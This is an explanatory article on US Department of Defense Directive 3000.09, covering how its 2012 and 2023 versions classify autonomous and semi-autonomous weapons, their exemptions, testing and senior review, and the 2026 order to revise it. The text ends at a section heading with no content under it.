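# US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 and the mistaken belief that it bans autonomous weapons

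## What Directive 3000.09 is and which version is in force

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is the policy under which the US military develops, tests, buys and uses autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator once someone has activated them. The department first issued it in November 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. The latest public text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve each attack before it happens. Many people wrongly believe that the directive contains these rules.

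The directive sets conditions on autonomous weapons. Designers must build them so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard the directive does not define. The weapons must pass realistic testing. Some also need approval from named senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. Those officials can stop a particular weapon by refusing approval, which is the closest the directive comes to a prohibition. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing paper for members of Congress, states that, contrary to a number of news reports, US policy does not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons.

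### In, on and out of the loop

An army base might have a gun battery for shooting down attacking drones, with three settings. In the first, the computer displays a drone that the radar has detected, and the gun fires only if a soldier approves the shot, so the human is "in the loop." In the second, the computer selects the drone and fires by itself while a soldier watches and can stop it, so the human is "on the loop." In the third, the computer selects and fires with nobody supervising, so the human is "out of the loop." The gun, the radar and most of the software could be identical in all three. The Congressional Research Service notes that the directive's categories also depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting and attacking targets, and much less on the technology's sophistication.

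The directive does not use the "loop" phrases. The Congressional Research Service matches them to the directive's own terms: "in the loop" to semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" to operator-supervised autonomous weapons (called "human-supervised" in the 2012 text), and "out of the loop" to full autonomy. These matches are useful but rough, because many people take "in the loop" to mean that a human approves every shot. With a semi-autonomous weapon, the operator may select a whole group of targets, such as a particular formation of tanks, and the weapon may time its own shots, so one human decision can cover several shots.

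The directive allows all three arrangements. The battery in its second setting would not need the extra approval from senior officials if it was defending a staffed base against an attack too fast or too heavy for people to handle shot by shot. This exemption alone makes it hard to read the directive as requiring a human in the loop.

A related idea is the tool-only limit, under which an AI system may advise a person or carry out that person's specific decision, but may not choose and act by itself. For the battery, this rule would permit the first setting and forbid the other two. It would forbid the second setting despite the soldier's stop button, because the computer has already chosen the target and will fire unless somebody intervenes. Anyone who reads the directive as a human-in-the-loop rule is in effect reading it as a tool-only limit on weapons.

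### An internal policy, not a statute

A directive is one of several kinds of document, along with instructions and manuals, that the Department of Defense uses to set its own policy. According to an archived page of the department's *DoD Issuances Website*, these documents codify policy, assign responsibilities, delegate authority and put federal law and presidential orders into effect. Ashton Carter signed the 2012 version of 3000.09 as deputy secretary of defense. Kathleen Hicks held the same post when she approved the 2023 version, which cancelled the 2012 version. Congress did not vote on either, and the department can replace the current version without a vote in Congress.

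The directive binds only the department: the Office of the Secretary, the military services, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands, the defence agencies and every other body inside it. It does not apply to the CIA, police forces or foreign governments. It places no general duty on weapons manufacturers or AI developers, but it affects companies through the department programmes they work on, because it covers the design, development, acquisition and testing of weapons as well as their use. For example, a manufacturer that wants to sell the Army an autonomous weapon has to produce one that the Army can get through the directive's process.

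Congress has so far legislated more on oversight of the directive than on its content. The defence policy act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Secretary to notify the defence committees of any change to 3000.09 within 30 days and explain the reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service. The department still decides whether to make a change.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defence act, finished on 10 June 2026, would write into statute the directive's review process and its duty to ensure appropriate levels of human judgment. The proposal would make little sense if these rules were already statute. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the text as largely endorsing the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons, and quotes its call to "maximize uses" of the technology. The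 draft does contain a categorical ban on using AI or autonomy for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

### From the 2012 text to the 2023 reissue

The stated purpose of the original directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), was to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". These are uses of force against people or objects that commanders and operators did not mean to attack. The week after the directive was issued, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, published a note quoting the department's list of causes of failure, which includes human error, coding mistakes, degraded communications and enemy cyber attacks.

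A policy meant to minimise failures assumes that the weapons will exist and that soldiers will fire them. The 2023 glossary defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission, not as reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson similarly said the policy exists so that the department can develop and field autonomous weapons safely, responsibly and lawfully if it needs to.

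The directive then did not change in substance for more than ten years. The department's amendment of 8 May 2017 only corrected organisational titles and references, and the amended text describes these changes as "administrative".

The reissue of 25 January 2023 fully replaced the previous version, but the directive's core was unchanged, according to the department's own news story, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023). The story attributed the update to advances in technology, the department's reorganisation and a different security environment. The Department of Defense's press release, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, gives another reason, which is that internal rules require directives to be renewed within certain periods. An official speaking on background called the result "a clarification, not a major change"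 in a version of the news story published by ASDNews as *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023).

Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, said one goal was a common understanding of the directive's content "both inside and outside the Pentagon" (Breaking Defense, *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role*, 2023). His remark suggests that officials thought people in both places had misunderstood the first version.

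The two texts mostly support the officials' account. The central sentence on human judgment is the same in both, except that "shall" became "will". The 2023 text adds a working group to support the senior reviewers, ties the use of AI to the department's ethical principles for AI, and requires that weapons complete their attacks within an intended geographic area as well as an intended time.

However, some of the smaller edits loosen the policy. The 2023 version replaces the 2012 commitment that testing and training would "ensure" that weapons function as anticipated with a commitment to "sufficient confidence" that they will. It also adds an exemption from senior review for supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against incoming attacks.

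The 2012 text required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if they lost contact with their operators, they would not select and attack targets that no authorised person had chosen. The 2023 text no longer includes this as a separate rule. The practical loss may be small, because a weapon with a mode intended for selecting and attacking such targets would now count as autonomous and would normally need senior review. But reviewers now decide what a fixed design rule used to settle, which seems to be more than a "clarification".

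### The update that President Trump ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gives the Secretary of War 90 days to issue an update to Directive 3000.09, which put the deadline at 3 September, and it orders a review of the directive every year from then on. (The Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a second name since an executive order of September 2025.)

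The memorandum does not specify what the update should change. It calls for consistency with a broader policy of speeding up AI adoption and removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The same policy requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A soldier watching the gun battery, ready to press the stop button, would seem to satisfy that definition, which does not require anyone to approve a shot in advance. The memorandum's wording therefore supports a faster process more than a stricter one, and does not support a human-in-the-loop rule.

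The yearly review may matter as much as the first update. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive is now on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The 2023 press release shows that the department already had rules about renewing its directives, but under them the 2012 text stayed in force for a decade. CSIS also wants the department to widen its definition of an autonomous weapon to cover every step from finding a target to striking it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours a more modest revision.

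Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, responded quickly to the order. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dated 12 June, Gallego (2026) warned that a rushed revision could shorten testing or limit the human judgment of commanders and operators. He argued that if a hastily fielded weapon killed friendly troops or local civilians, the allied host country might restrict American access to its bases or airspace. Adversaries would then have a motive to manipulate the weapon to cause such an incident. Gallego asked if the department had assessed whether adversaries seek to exploit incidents in this way, and requested any such assessment.

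Gallego also asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire, including incidents caused by targeting recommendations from AI decision-support software. He asked whether the department had briefed allies on autonomous weapons in or passing through their territory, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new Pentagon body, had staff dedicated to preventing and responding to civilian harm. He set a deadline of 26 June for answers. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, which first reported the letter, added that the department has said little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons. Gallego criticized the rewrite but did not treat the existing directive as a ban. In his letter, he describes it as a source of "rigorous procedures" and assumes that the United States will field these weapons.

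The update was due by 3 September, but searches of the web and the defence press up to 6 December 2026 found no updated directive. The Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still dated 3000.09 to 25 January 2023 on 13 August 2026, but that was three weeks before the deadline. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems, and an internal memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the target for its initial operations. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) covered that memo on 2 December without mentioning 3000.09, which is only a weak hint that the directive had not been updated.

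The department may have issued a new text without releasing it. It keeps some directives behind a login, and the June memorandum called for a classified annex of its own. Under the 30-day rule, the Secretary would still have to tell the defence committees about the change, but not the public. The version of 25 January 2023 is the latest public one, and it is probably still in force.

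## Which weapons the directive counts as autonomous

The directive sorts weapons by who selects their targets, using definitions in the glossary of the 2023 text. A weapon's category largely determines whether senior officials have to approve it.

Under the Department of Defense's definition, a weapon system is autonomous if it "can select and engage targets" with no more input from an operator after someone has switched it on. Selecting a target means identifying it for attack, and engaging it means attacking it. A weapon must do both by itself to meet the definition. A radar that identifies aircraft but cannot fire does not qualify, nor does a missile that steers itself into a ship an operator chose.

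This category also includes operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems, whose operators can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", including when the weapon has malfunctioned. The gun battery described earlier is one of these in its second setting. But attacks on a defended base can come so fast that the operators cannot prevent a wrong shot, though they can shut the system down afterwards, as Paul Scharre and Horowitz pointed out in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015). Scharre led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, and Horowitz's office later rewrote it.

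A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Under the glossary's definition, it may still use autonomy to find, track and identify potential targets, show them to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer itself to the target on its final approach.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do, but a semi-autonomous weapon by what it is intended to do. A drone that can find and attack targets alone, but whose owners mean to use it only on targets they have picked, seems to fit both definitions. The directive deals with some of this overlap by requiring senior review for weapons that have both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, unless another exemption covers them.

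None of these definitions mentions artificial intelligence or computing power, so a weapon's complexity does not affect its category. Scharre and Horowitz separate three things that people mean by "autonomy": how far the machine depends on a person, how complex it is, and which task it performs. A mine and a toaster both run on simple switches and work unattended once set, but their tasks carry very different risks.

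Whether a weapon flies itself also doesn't affect whether the directive counts it as autonomous. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes the Air Force's planned collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed aircraft that would accompany a piloted one, as largely autonomous in flight, with the human pilot overseeing the use of force. He also imagines a later version that a commander sends out against enemy bombers and that launches missiles at the ones it identifies. Only the later version would select its own targets, although both might fly the same way.

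Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, a commentary on the reissued directive, found the core of the definitions unchanged. The most visible edit replaced "human operator" in the Department of Defense's 2012 text with "operator". The glossaries of both versions define an operator as a person, so the change is less serious than it looks.

A less noticeable edit changed the definition of target selection. The 2012 text defined it as the "determination" that a target "is to be engaged", and the 2023 text defines it as the "identification" of a target for engagement. A determination sounds like a decision, but the directive also allows semi-autonomous weapons to identify targets, as long as they identify only potential ones and a person chooses among them. The new word seems to make the boundary between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons slightly harder to see, though there is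 no sign that the department meant to move it.

### Specific target groups and missiles that find their target after launch

Scharre considered the addition of a definition for "specific target groups" the most significant change. Both versions let a semi-autonomous weapon attack such groups, but the 2012 text never defined the phrase, which Scharre calls a source of "considerable confusion". It was unclear how loosely an operator could describe a target and still have selected it. If "enemy tanks" was a specific group, then a drone ordered to hunt for enemy tanks was only semi-autonomous, and very few weapons would ever have counted as autonomous.

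Under the 2023 glossary, a target group must be discrete, such as a particular formation of tanks, flight of aircraft or flotilla of ships. A general class of targets does not qualify, and neither does a type, "such as a particular model of tank or aircraft". An operator who sends a missile against four ships that a patrol plane has just reported has selected a group. If the operator instead sends it to look for any enemy destroyer, the missile selects the ship.

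Many existing weapons are close to this line. Some missiles and torpedoes are launched before their own sensors can detect the target. They travel towards where it should be, then switch on a seeker to find it, which engineers call locking on after launch. Scharre and Horowitz trace the method to Germany's Wren torpedo of the Second World War. The Wren ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on two underwater microphones and steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. The submarine's crew had already chosen the target by finding an enemy ship and firing at it.

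The glossary classes such weapons as semi-autonomous provided that their users rely on tactics, techniques and procedures to "maximize the probability" that, when the seeker switches on, the only targets in its view are ones the operator selected. Scharre and Horowitz explain that homing weapons meet this condition because the seeker sees a fairly narrow area for a fairly short time, and because crews launch them in a particular direction at a particular target. The condition requires a high probability, not a guarantee. It also depends on how crews use the missile as well as on its design. If a crew fired the same missile into a crowded strait without those procedures, the missile would no longer fit this part of the definition.

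A weapon can count as "semi-autonomous" even if no one is supervising it. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* gives the example of a missile that homes in on radars. A pilot who believes an enemy radar is ahead launches the missile, which flies some distance, turns on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it. No human can control the missile after launch, even if the radar is on top of a school. In a passage that Lipton (2023) quoted in the *New York Times*, Scharre compared homing missiles to "an attack dog sent by police to run down a suspect".

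A weapon under closer human supervision can still fall into the more autonomous category. A gun battery is autonomous even with a soldier ready to stop it, while a missile that nobody can recall is semi-autonomous.

### What the directive leaves out

The directive covers non-lethal and non-physical force as well as lethal force, so a jammer that selects which enemy radars to jam could count as an autonomous weapon. But the 2023 text leaves out seven things altogether:

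- cyberspace capabilities, whether autonomous or semi-autonomous
- unarmed platforms, with or without people on board
- unguided munitions
- munitions that the operator guides manually, for example by laser or wire
- mines
- unexploded ordnance
- autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems

The 2012 list did not have the last item, and it excluded unarmed platforms only if they were uncrewed. The additions probably changed little, since the directive was always about weapons, but the last item matters for AI software that helps people choose targets.

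Some of the systems the directive excludes would otherwise come close to its definition of an autonomous weapon. A mine attacks whatever sets it off, with no operator involved, and Scharre and Horowitz use it as an example of a device with the human out of the loop. Malware that selected which enemy computers to disable might also fit. Excluded systems are still subject to rules elsewhere. Horowitz told reporters in January 2023 that other policies govern cyber systems and that the department saw no need to add them to this one, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

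### Hard cases

Israel's Harpy drone has existed since the early 1990s. An operator launches it towards a broad area, where it flies a search pattern until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it. The operator does not know which radar it will hit. If the Pentagon bought the Harpy, it would have to treat the drone as autonomous, because the operator chooses a class of targets, enemy radars, rather than a specific group. The radar-homing missile in the ChinaTalk example attacks the same kind of target but is semi-autonomous, because its pilot has a particular radar in mind.

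The Harpy also shows that a weapon need not be sophisticated to meet the definition. A 2014 post on Just Security listed it among "simple autonomous weapons" and raised the question of why militaries did not use more of them. According to Scharre and Horowitz, the United States had a similar weapon in the 1980s, a version of the Tomahawk missile that loitered in search of ships, but gave it up in the 1990s.

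Some writers set a much higher standard for autonomy than the directive does. CSIS states that no one has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a drone that can plan its own route, navigate without GPS, find its target and choose how to strike it. A weapon can fall short of that standard and still count as autonomous under the directive, as long as it selects and attacks targets without an operator.

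The Altius, a family of drones from the American defence company Anduril, is hard to classify because it can do more alone than its operators allow. Tan reports that the Altius 600 and 700 can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks as a swarm, and that Anduril has marketed them as having an "operator on the loop". But Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that once the drone has found a potential target, the operator still makes the final decision to attack or abort. Tan concludes that the Altius could be an autonomous weapon but is reportedly run as a semi-autonomous one, through both its design and its operating procedures.

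Under the directive, the drone's classification may depend on whether its software or only an agreement among its users prevents it from attacking without consent. If the software has no setting that allows such attacks, the drone is semi-autonomous. If the setting exists and the users have merely agreed to leave it off, the word "can" in the definition suggests that the drone is autonomous, but the answer depends on whether anyone intends the setting for use. Commanders would need specific approval to switch it on later, because the directive requires approval for any use or modification of a weapon that falls outside the exemptions.

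The same problem can arise in reverse, when soldiers may have let a weapon do more than its maker describes. The Turkish company STM says that a human operator fully controls strikes by its Kargu-2 drone. A 2021 United Nations report described the drone's use in Libya against convoys and retreating forces, without a data connection to the operator. Tan notes that some analysts took this to mean that the Kargu-2 was fully autonomous there, which STM disputes. Under the directive, the drone's classification would depend on whether an operator had already selected those particular convoys. The lack of a data connection would not settle it, since a homing missile has none either.

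Tan considers a case in which an aircraft spots a formation of tanks and a brigade launches a swarm of drones against it 20 minutes later. At launch this looks like a semi-autonomous attack, because the glossary lists a particular formation of tanks as an example of a specific target group. But by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Tan thinks it is uncertain whether the swarm may now search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, and whether the commander would be responsible if the swarm attacked unlawfully.

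The answer probably depends on how the drones recognise a tank. If they followed each vehicle as the formation broke up, or could tell one tank from another by some unique signature, the operator's selection would still apply to the same tanks. If they can recognise only that something is a tank, they could attack any tank nearby, and the operator has in effect selected a type of target inside an area, which is very close to what the glossary rules out.

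The directive also requires a weapon to stop or get further input from an operator if it cannot complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. This helps a little, but scattered tanks may still be inside the area, and 20 minutes may be well within the time limit. A cautious commander would make "the formation is still together" one of the limits, which the directive would allow but does not clearly require.

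Finally, AI software that only proposes targets to people is not an autonomous weapon system, because it does not engage targets itself. If it is part of a weapon system, it is cuing potential targets to operators, which the glossary expressly permits in semi-autonomous weapons. If it stands alone, it may fall outside the directive, which excludes systems that are not weapon systems.

Which of these is right depends on what counts as part of a weapon system, and the directive refers readers to the department's general military dictionary for that definition. Scharre and Horowitz define a weapon system broadly, to include the munition, launcher, sensors, targeting process and communications links, even if these are spread over several vehicles. On that view, a lot of targeting software is part of a weapon system. If someone connected the software to a launcher so that its proposals became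 firing orders without a person's approval, the combination would be autonomous, because it would select and engage targets.

### The dispute over the semi-autonomous category

Mark Gubrud (2015) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the semi-autonomous category lets through weapons that in practice find their own targets. He noted that such weapons may have every technical ability of a fully autonomous weapon except target selection. The operator can select the target before the weapon starts looking for it, so the weapon may still go on what Gubrud calls "a hunting mission".

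Gubrud's main example was the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, which was then entering production for the US military. In a video from its maker, Lockheed Martin, the missile avoids unexpected threats, searches for an enemy fleet, identifies the one ship it will attack and plans its final approach, all without contact with a human decision-maker. In December 2013 he asked officials at a Pentagon robotics event whether this was an autonomous weapon, but they did not answer. John Markoff of the *New York Times* later confirmed that the Pentagon classed it as semi-autonomous.

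Gubrud was especially concerned about what happens when the missile approaches a ship it has not encountered before. Its computers compare radar and infrared signals with a database, score how well the ship matches, and attack if the score is high enough. The threshold must be below complete certainty, or the missile would never hit anything. The software therefore has to determine, with some chance of error, whether the ship is the enemy cruiser the operator selected or a cruise liner. Gubrud wrote that if the human only has to nominate the target, even the Terminator might qualify as semi-autonomous.

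Gubrud proposed a simpler rule, which he called "autonomy without mystery". Under this rule, any system that operates without further human intervention is autonomous. He argued that if the system does what its users intended, this shows only that it has not malfunctioned yet. The rule would cover many homing missiles already in service. Gubrud did not want to ban all of these, and suggested that a treaty could list the kinds of weapons states may keep.

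Scharre and Horowitz reply that the operator's choice still limits what a homing weapon can do. The person who launches it has decided to destroy a specific target, and the weapon does not roam over a wide area or wait for a target to appear. Better target recognition makes it more likely to hit the ship that the person chose, and they argue that guided weapons have given people more control over force than they had when air forces carpet-bombed whole cities. They also object to Gubrud's kind of definition because, if the Wren torpedo counts as autonomous, militaries have used autonomous weapons since the 1940s, and the word no longer identifies what worries people about future ones. Gubrud answered that future weapons were exactly his concern, and that the anti-ship missile gave a glimpse of them.

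The reply works well for the Wren, whose crew had found a ship and fired at it. It seems weaker for a missile that flies for a long time and then searches. During a longer flight, the target may move further and more ships may enter the area, so hitting the right ship depends more on the missile's own recognition software. The directive sets no maximum distance, flight time or search area. It relies on procedures to ensure that the operator's choice determines what the weapon attacks, and outsiders mostly cannot see those procedures.

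The 2023 glossary partly addresses Gubrud's complaint. He had asked how an operator may specify a target, and whether the answer would grow more permissive as technology advanced. The new definition makes it fairly clear that a weapon searching for a general class of target is autonomous. But Gubrud wanted to prohibit such weapons, and the directive only requires senior review for most of them. It also still classes his anti-ship missile as semi-autonomous, as long as someone first selects a particular ship or flotilla.

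### Proposals in 2026 to redraw the definitions

President Trump's June 2026 order to update the directive led to new proposals for its definitions. Tan wants the Pentagon to keep the existing categories but explain how they apply to current weapons and how tightly bounded a specific target group must be, so that soldiers know what to do in cases like the scattered tanks. Tan also wants it to state where newer uses of AI belong. Tan's example is what the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI agents would combine incoming data and propose courses of action to commanders, and could also carry out multistep plans.

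CSIS proposes a larger change, which is to define an autonomous weapon system as "any agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether the agent is inside a munition or is the software commanding it. It argues that the directive's test is about what a system does, but that people apply it only to the drone or munition that delivers the force. Software that merges sensor feeds, assigns targets and determines when to strike can also select and engage targets. CSIS wants the rules on testing and accountability to cover this software. It is not trying to slow the technology down, and it urges the US military to start experimenting with autonomy now.

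Tan's proposal would probably help more with the hard cases, because most of them depend on what counts as selecting a target. The CSIS definition would make clear that software commanding a swarm can be an autonomous weapon. The current text already implies this if "weapon system" has the broad meaning that Scharre and Horowitz give it. Saying so explicitly would still be useful, because a programme office could otherwise argue that its software is not a weapon system, so the directive does not apply.

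The CSIS proposal is less clear about software that only recommends targets. CSIS writes that its change would bring in any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which seems to include such software. But its proposed definition covers only agents capable of both selecting and engaging targets without an operator. A program that gives a commander a list of targets to approve does not do that, so it would remain outside the definition.

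## How senior review, testing, exemptions and waivers work

Under the directive, every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon must pass testing and a legal review. Senior officials must also approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless its intended use is on a short list of exemptions or the Deputy Secretary of Defense grants a waiver.

Suppose the Army wants a loitering munition, a small drone that carries a warhead and circles over an area until it finds a target. An operator sets the search area and a time limit. The munition then looks for vehicles that carry air-defence radars and dives into the first one it recognises, without further approval. Like the Harpy, it counts as autonomous because the operator chooses only the type of target.

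The Army could start work on it without senior review. The reviewers first become involved before "formal development", which for a major programme begins at Milestone B, the decision to start full engineering work. For smaller programmes it begins after a preliminary design review, at the end of the phase for maturing the technology and reducing its risks. In January 2023 Horowitz told reporters that the directive does not cover science and technology work, which Breaking Defense described as lab work, pre-prototypes and field experiments. The publication placed even the most advanced autonomous programmes of the time at this stage, including the collaborative combat aircraft and the Navy's uncrewed ship Sea Hunter.

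Horowitz later wrote that the directive does not limit research, prototyping or experimentation "in any way". This is a little too strong, because the directive applies to design and testing, but he is right that such work doesn't need approval under it. The Army, for example, could fly prototype munitions against dummy radars for years without that approval.

### Testing and legal review

The testing rules apply to every route through the Pentagon's purchasing system, including fast-track programmes. The 2023 directive requires "rigorous" checks of hardware and software, and "realistic" tests of whether the weapon meets its technical requirements and works in the hands of troops. Together with training and doctrine, these must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected against enemies who adapt to it. They must also show that it will keep its attacks within the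 time, area and other limits its commander intended, and that it is robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures.

The test range for the radar-hunting munition would need crews who switch their radars off, move them and put out decoys that transmit the same signal, because real crews would do this. A test against a radar that sits in an open field and transmits continuously would not be enough. Under the 2023 text, the enemy's countermeasures should be "realistic and practicable", so the Army presumably does not have to test against countermeasures that no enemy could carry out.

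If the munition's time runs out before it finds a radar, it must stop or get more input from an operator. An enemy might be jamming its radio link by then, so its designers would probably make it disarm by default. It should also stop its attack if the truck it is following leaves the search area.

The directive also requires repeated cyber tests, and the weapon's protection against tampering and hacking must be proportionate to the harm an unintended attack could do. An enemy who fed the munition false navigation signals, for example, might shift its search area onto friendly radars.

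Weapons that use AI face tests that were not in the 2012 text. Testers must verify that the AI is robust according to its design requirements, and confirm that people can quickly reprogram the weapon's algorithms on new data. Quick reprogramming would matter for the munition because an enemy can probably change a radar's signal faster than the Army can build a new weapon. Both versions of the directive also require analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behaviour that nobody designed. For example, if the Army launched six munitions into one area, all six might dive at the same truck.

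The Army would also have to test later changes. The 2012 version of the directive required regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check that a software change has not broken anything. The 2023 version instead requires the "best-available" methods and leaves more of the detail to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's senior official for tests under realistic conditions. The Congressional Research Service reads the retesting rule as covering changes that result from machine learning. On that reading, a munition that kept learning in service would need more tests.

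The military services do the testing. The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering oversees the developmental tests. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the standards for operational tests and judges whether weapons on the director's oversight list have met them. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut the director's office budget by two-thirds. The cut wouldn't change the rules, but it would probably leave fewer people to check that the services follow them.

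There is some dispute about which mistakes the tests now have to prevent. The 2012 text defined an unintended engagement as force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators did not mean to target, while the 2023 text defines it as force "against" them. Human Rights Watch, which reviewed the new directive in 2023 with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, worries that the new wording leaves out a strike that hits its intended target but also damages civilian infrastructure. A Pentagon official told civil society groups that the aim was to broaden the definition. The worry seems overstated, because the new definition still includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

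The service that wants a weapon must also ensure that lawyers review it for consistency with domestic and international law, particularly the law of war. This duty covers semi-autonomous weapons too and applies whether or not a weapon needs senior review.

### The exemptions from senior review

The 2023 text exempts four groups of weapons from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, as long as they have no mode in which the department intends them to function as autonomous weapons
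- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that select and attack materiel targets in local defence, to intercept time-critical or saturation attacks on installations with personnel or on platforms with personnel on board
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that select and attack materiel targets to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operational deployment
- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, to materiel targets, in accordance with the department's separate directive on non-lethal weapons

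"Materiel" means equipment as opposed to people. A time-critical attack leaves people too little time to respond, and a saturation attack involves more incoming weapons than people can handle one by one. Exempt weapons must still go through testing, legal review and the department's ordinary purchasing procedures. Horowitz explains that defensive systems for bases and ships have existed for decades, and that ordinary reviews are enough to ensure their safety.

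The radar-hunting munition does not fit any of the exemptions because it selects its own targets, has no human supervising it, is not defending against an attack, and carries a warhead.

The exemptions were narrower in 2012. They covered static defence of crewed installations and defence from on board crewed platforms, but not "networked" defence, in which the weapon is somewhere other than the base or ship it protects. Breaking Defense argues that under the new rule, a remote weapon may keep firing after the network fails and its supervisor can no longer see what is happening. This could save lives if an enemy jams the network before a missile attack, but the weapon could also kill people by mistake, as Patriot air-defence launchers did in 2003. The directive does not state that this is allowed. The exemption covers only weapons designed so that operators can step in before the weapon does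 unacceptable damage, and one that keeps firing when nobody can reach it seems hard to fit into that description.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels is new, and it has looser conditions because it does not require the defence to be local, or the attack to be time-critical or on a large scale. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as "defending" the drone. His example was a robot dog that carries supplies and has an autonomous cannon to protect itself. If it came near an enemy tank formation, it could fight the tanks without anyone having sought senior approval for the cannon, as long as it did not target humans, although the article points out that enemy tanks usually have people inside.

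Kallenborn's reading is possible but generous. A reviewer could object that a robot that starts a fight is not defending itself, and the cannon would still need an operator who could stop it. But if the service decided that the cannon was exempt, senior reviewers might never see it.

The service that wants a weapon seems to make the first decision about whether it is exempt, because the directive makes the head of that service responsible for submitting any weapon that needs approval. Programmes have to document why a weapon is exempt, before formal development and again before fielding. Human Rights Watch complained that it was unclear who determines whether a weapon needs a review.

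### The approval before formal development

Three officials must approve the munition before the Army can begin formal development: the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the second-highest-ranking officer in the US military. Since all three have to agree, any one of them can stop it. The Department of Defense requires them to verify that:

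- the design allows commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment when they plan and carry out attacks with the weapon
- the weapon will complete its attacks within the intended time, area and other limits, or else stop or get more input from an operator
- the design and the plan for using the weapon account for risks to people and things that are not targets
- the design minimises the probability and consequences of failures, including through protections against tampering and hacking
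- there are plans for realistic tests, to a standard that reflects how much harm an unintended attack or outside interference could do
- for weapons that use AI, there are plans to follow the department's ethical principles and its strategy for responsible AI
- lawyers have completed a preliminary legal review in coordination with the department's General Counsel

The 2012 text had no criterion on risks to non-targets.

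The hardest part of the munition's review might well be the risk to non-targets. Airports and weather services also use radars, and an enemy can park a military radar next to a hospital. The reviewers might want evidence that the munition can distinguish civilian signals from military ones, or a rule against using it near cities. They would be judging designs and plans, since the Army would not yet have a finished weapon.

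The 2012 directive did not explain how to start a review. "It wasn't necessarily clear what to do, who do I talk to," Scharre told Breaking Defense. The 2023 text names the office that receives requests, then led by Horowitz, and includes a one-page flow chart of yes-or-no questions.

The new version also created the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group. Its members represent the three under secretaries, the General Counsel, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, and several parts of the Joint Staff, including the chairman's legal counsel. All members must be federal employees or active-duty service members. When a service requests it, the group advises whether a weapon needs senior review and helps find problems in advance. It also supports the senior officials during the review, but it cannot approve or refuse a weapon.

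Horowitz called the group "essentially a clearing house" for people with questions about the weapons they are developing, according to DefenseScoop. Kallenborn thought the group would be useful because the issues are so technical and context-dependent, though he thought a lot would depend on its members.

### The approval before fielding

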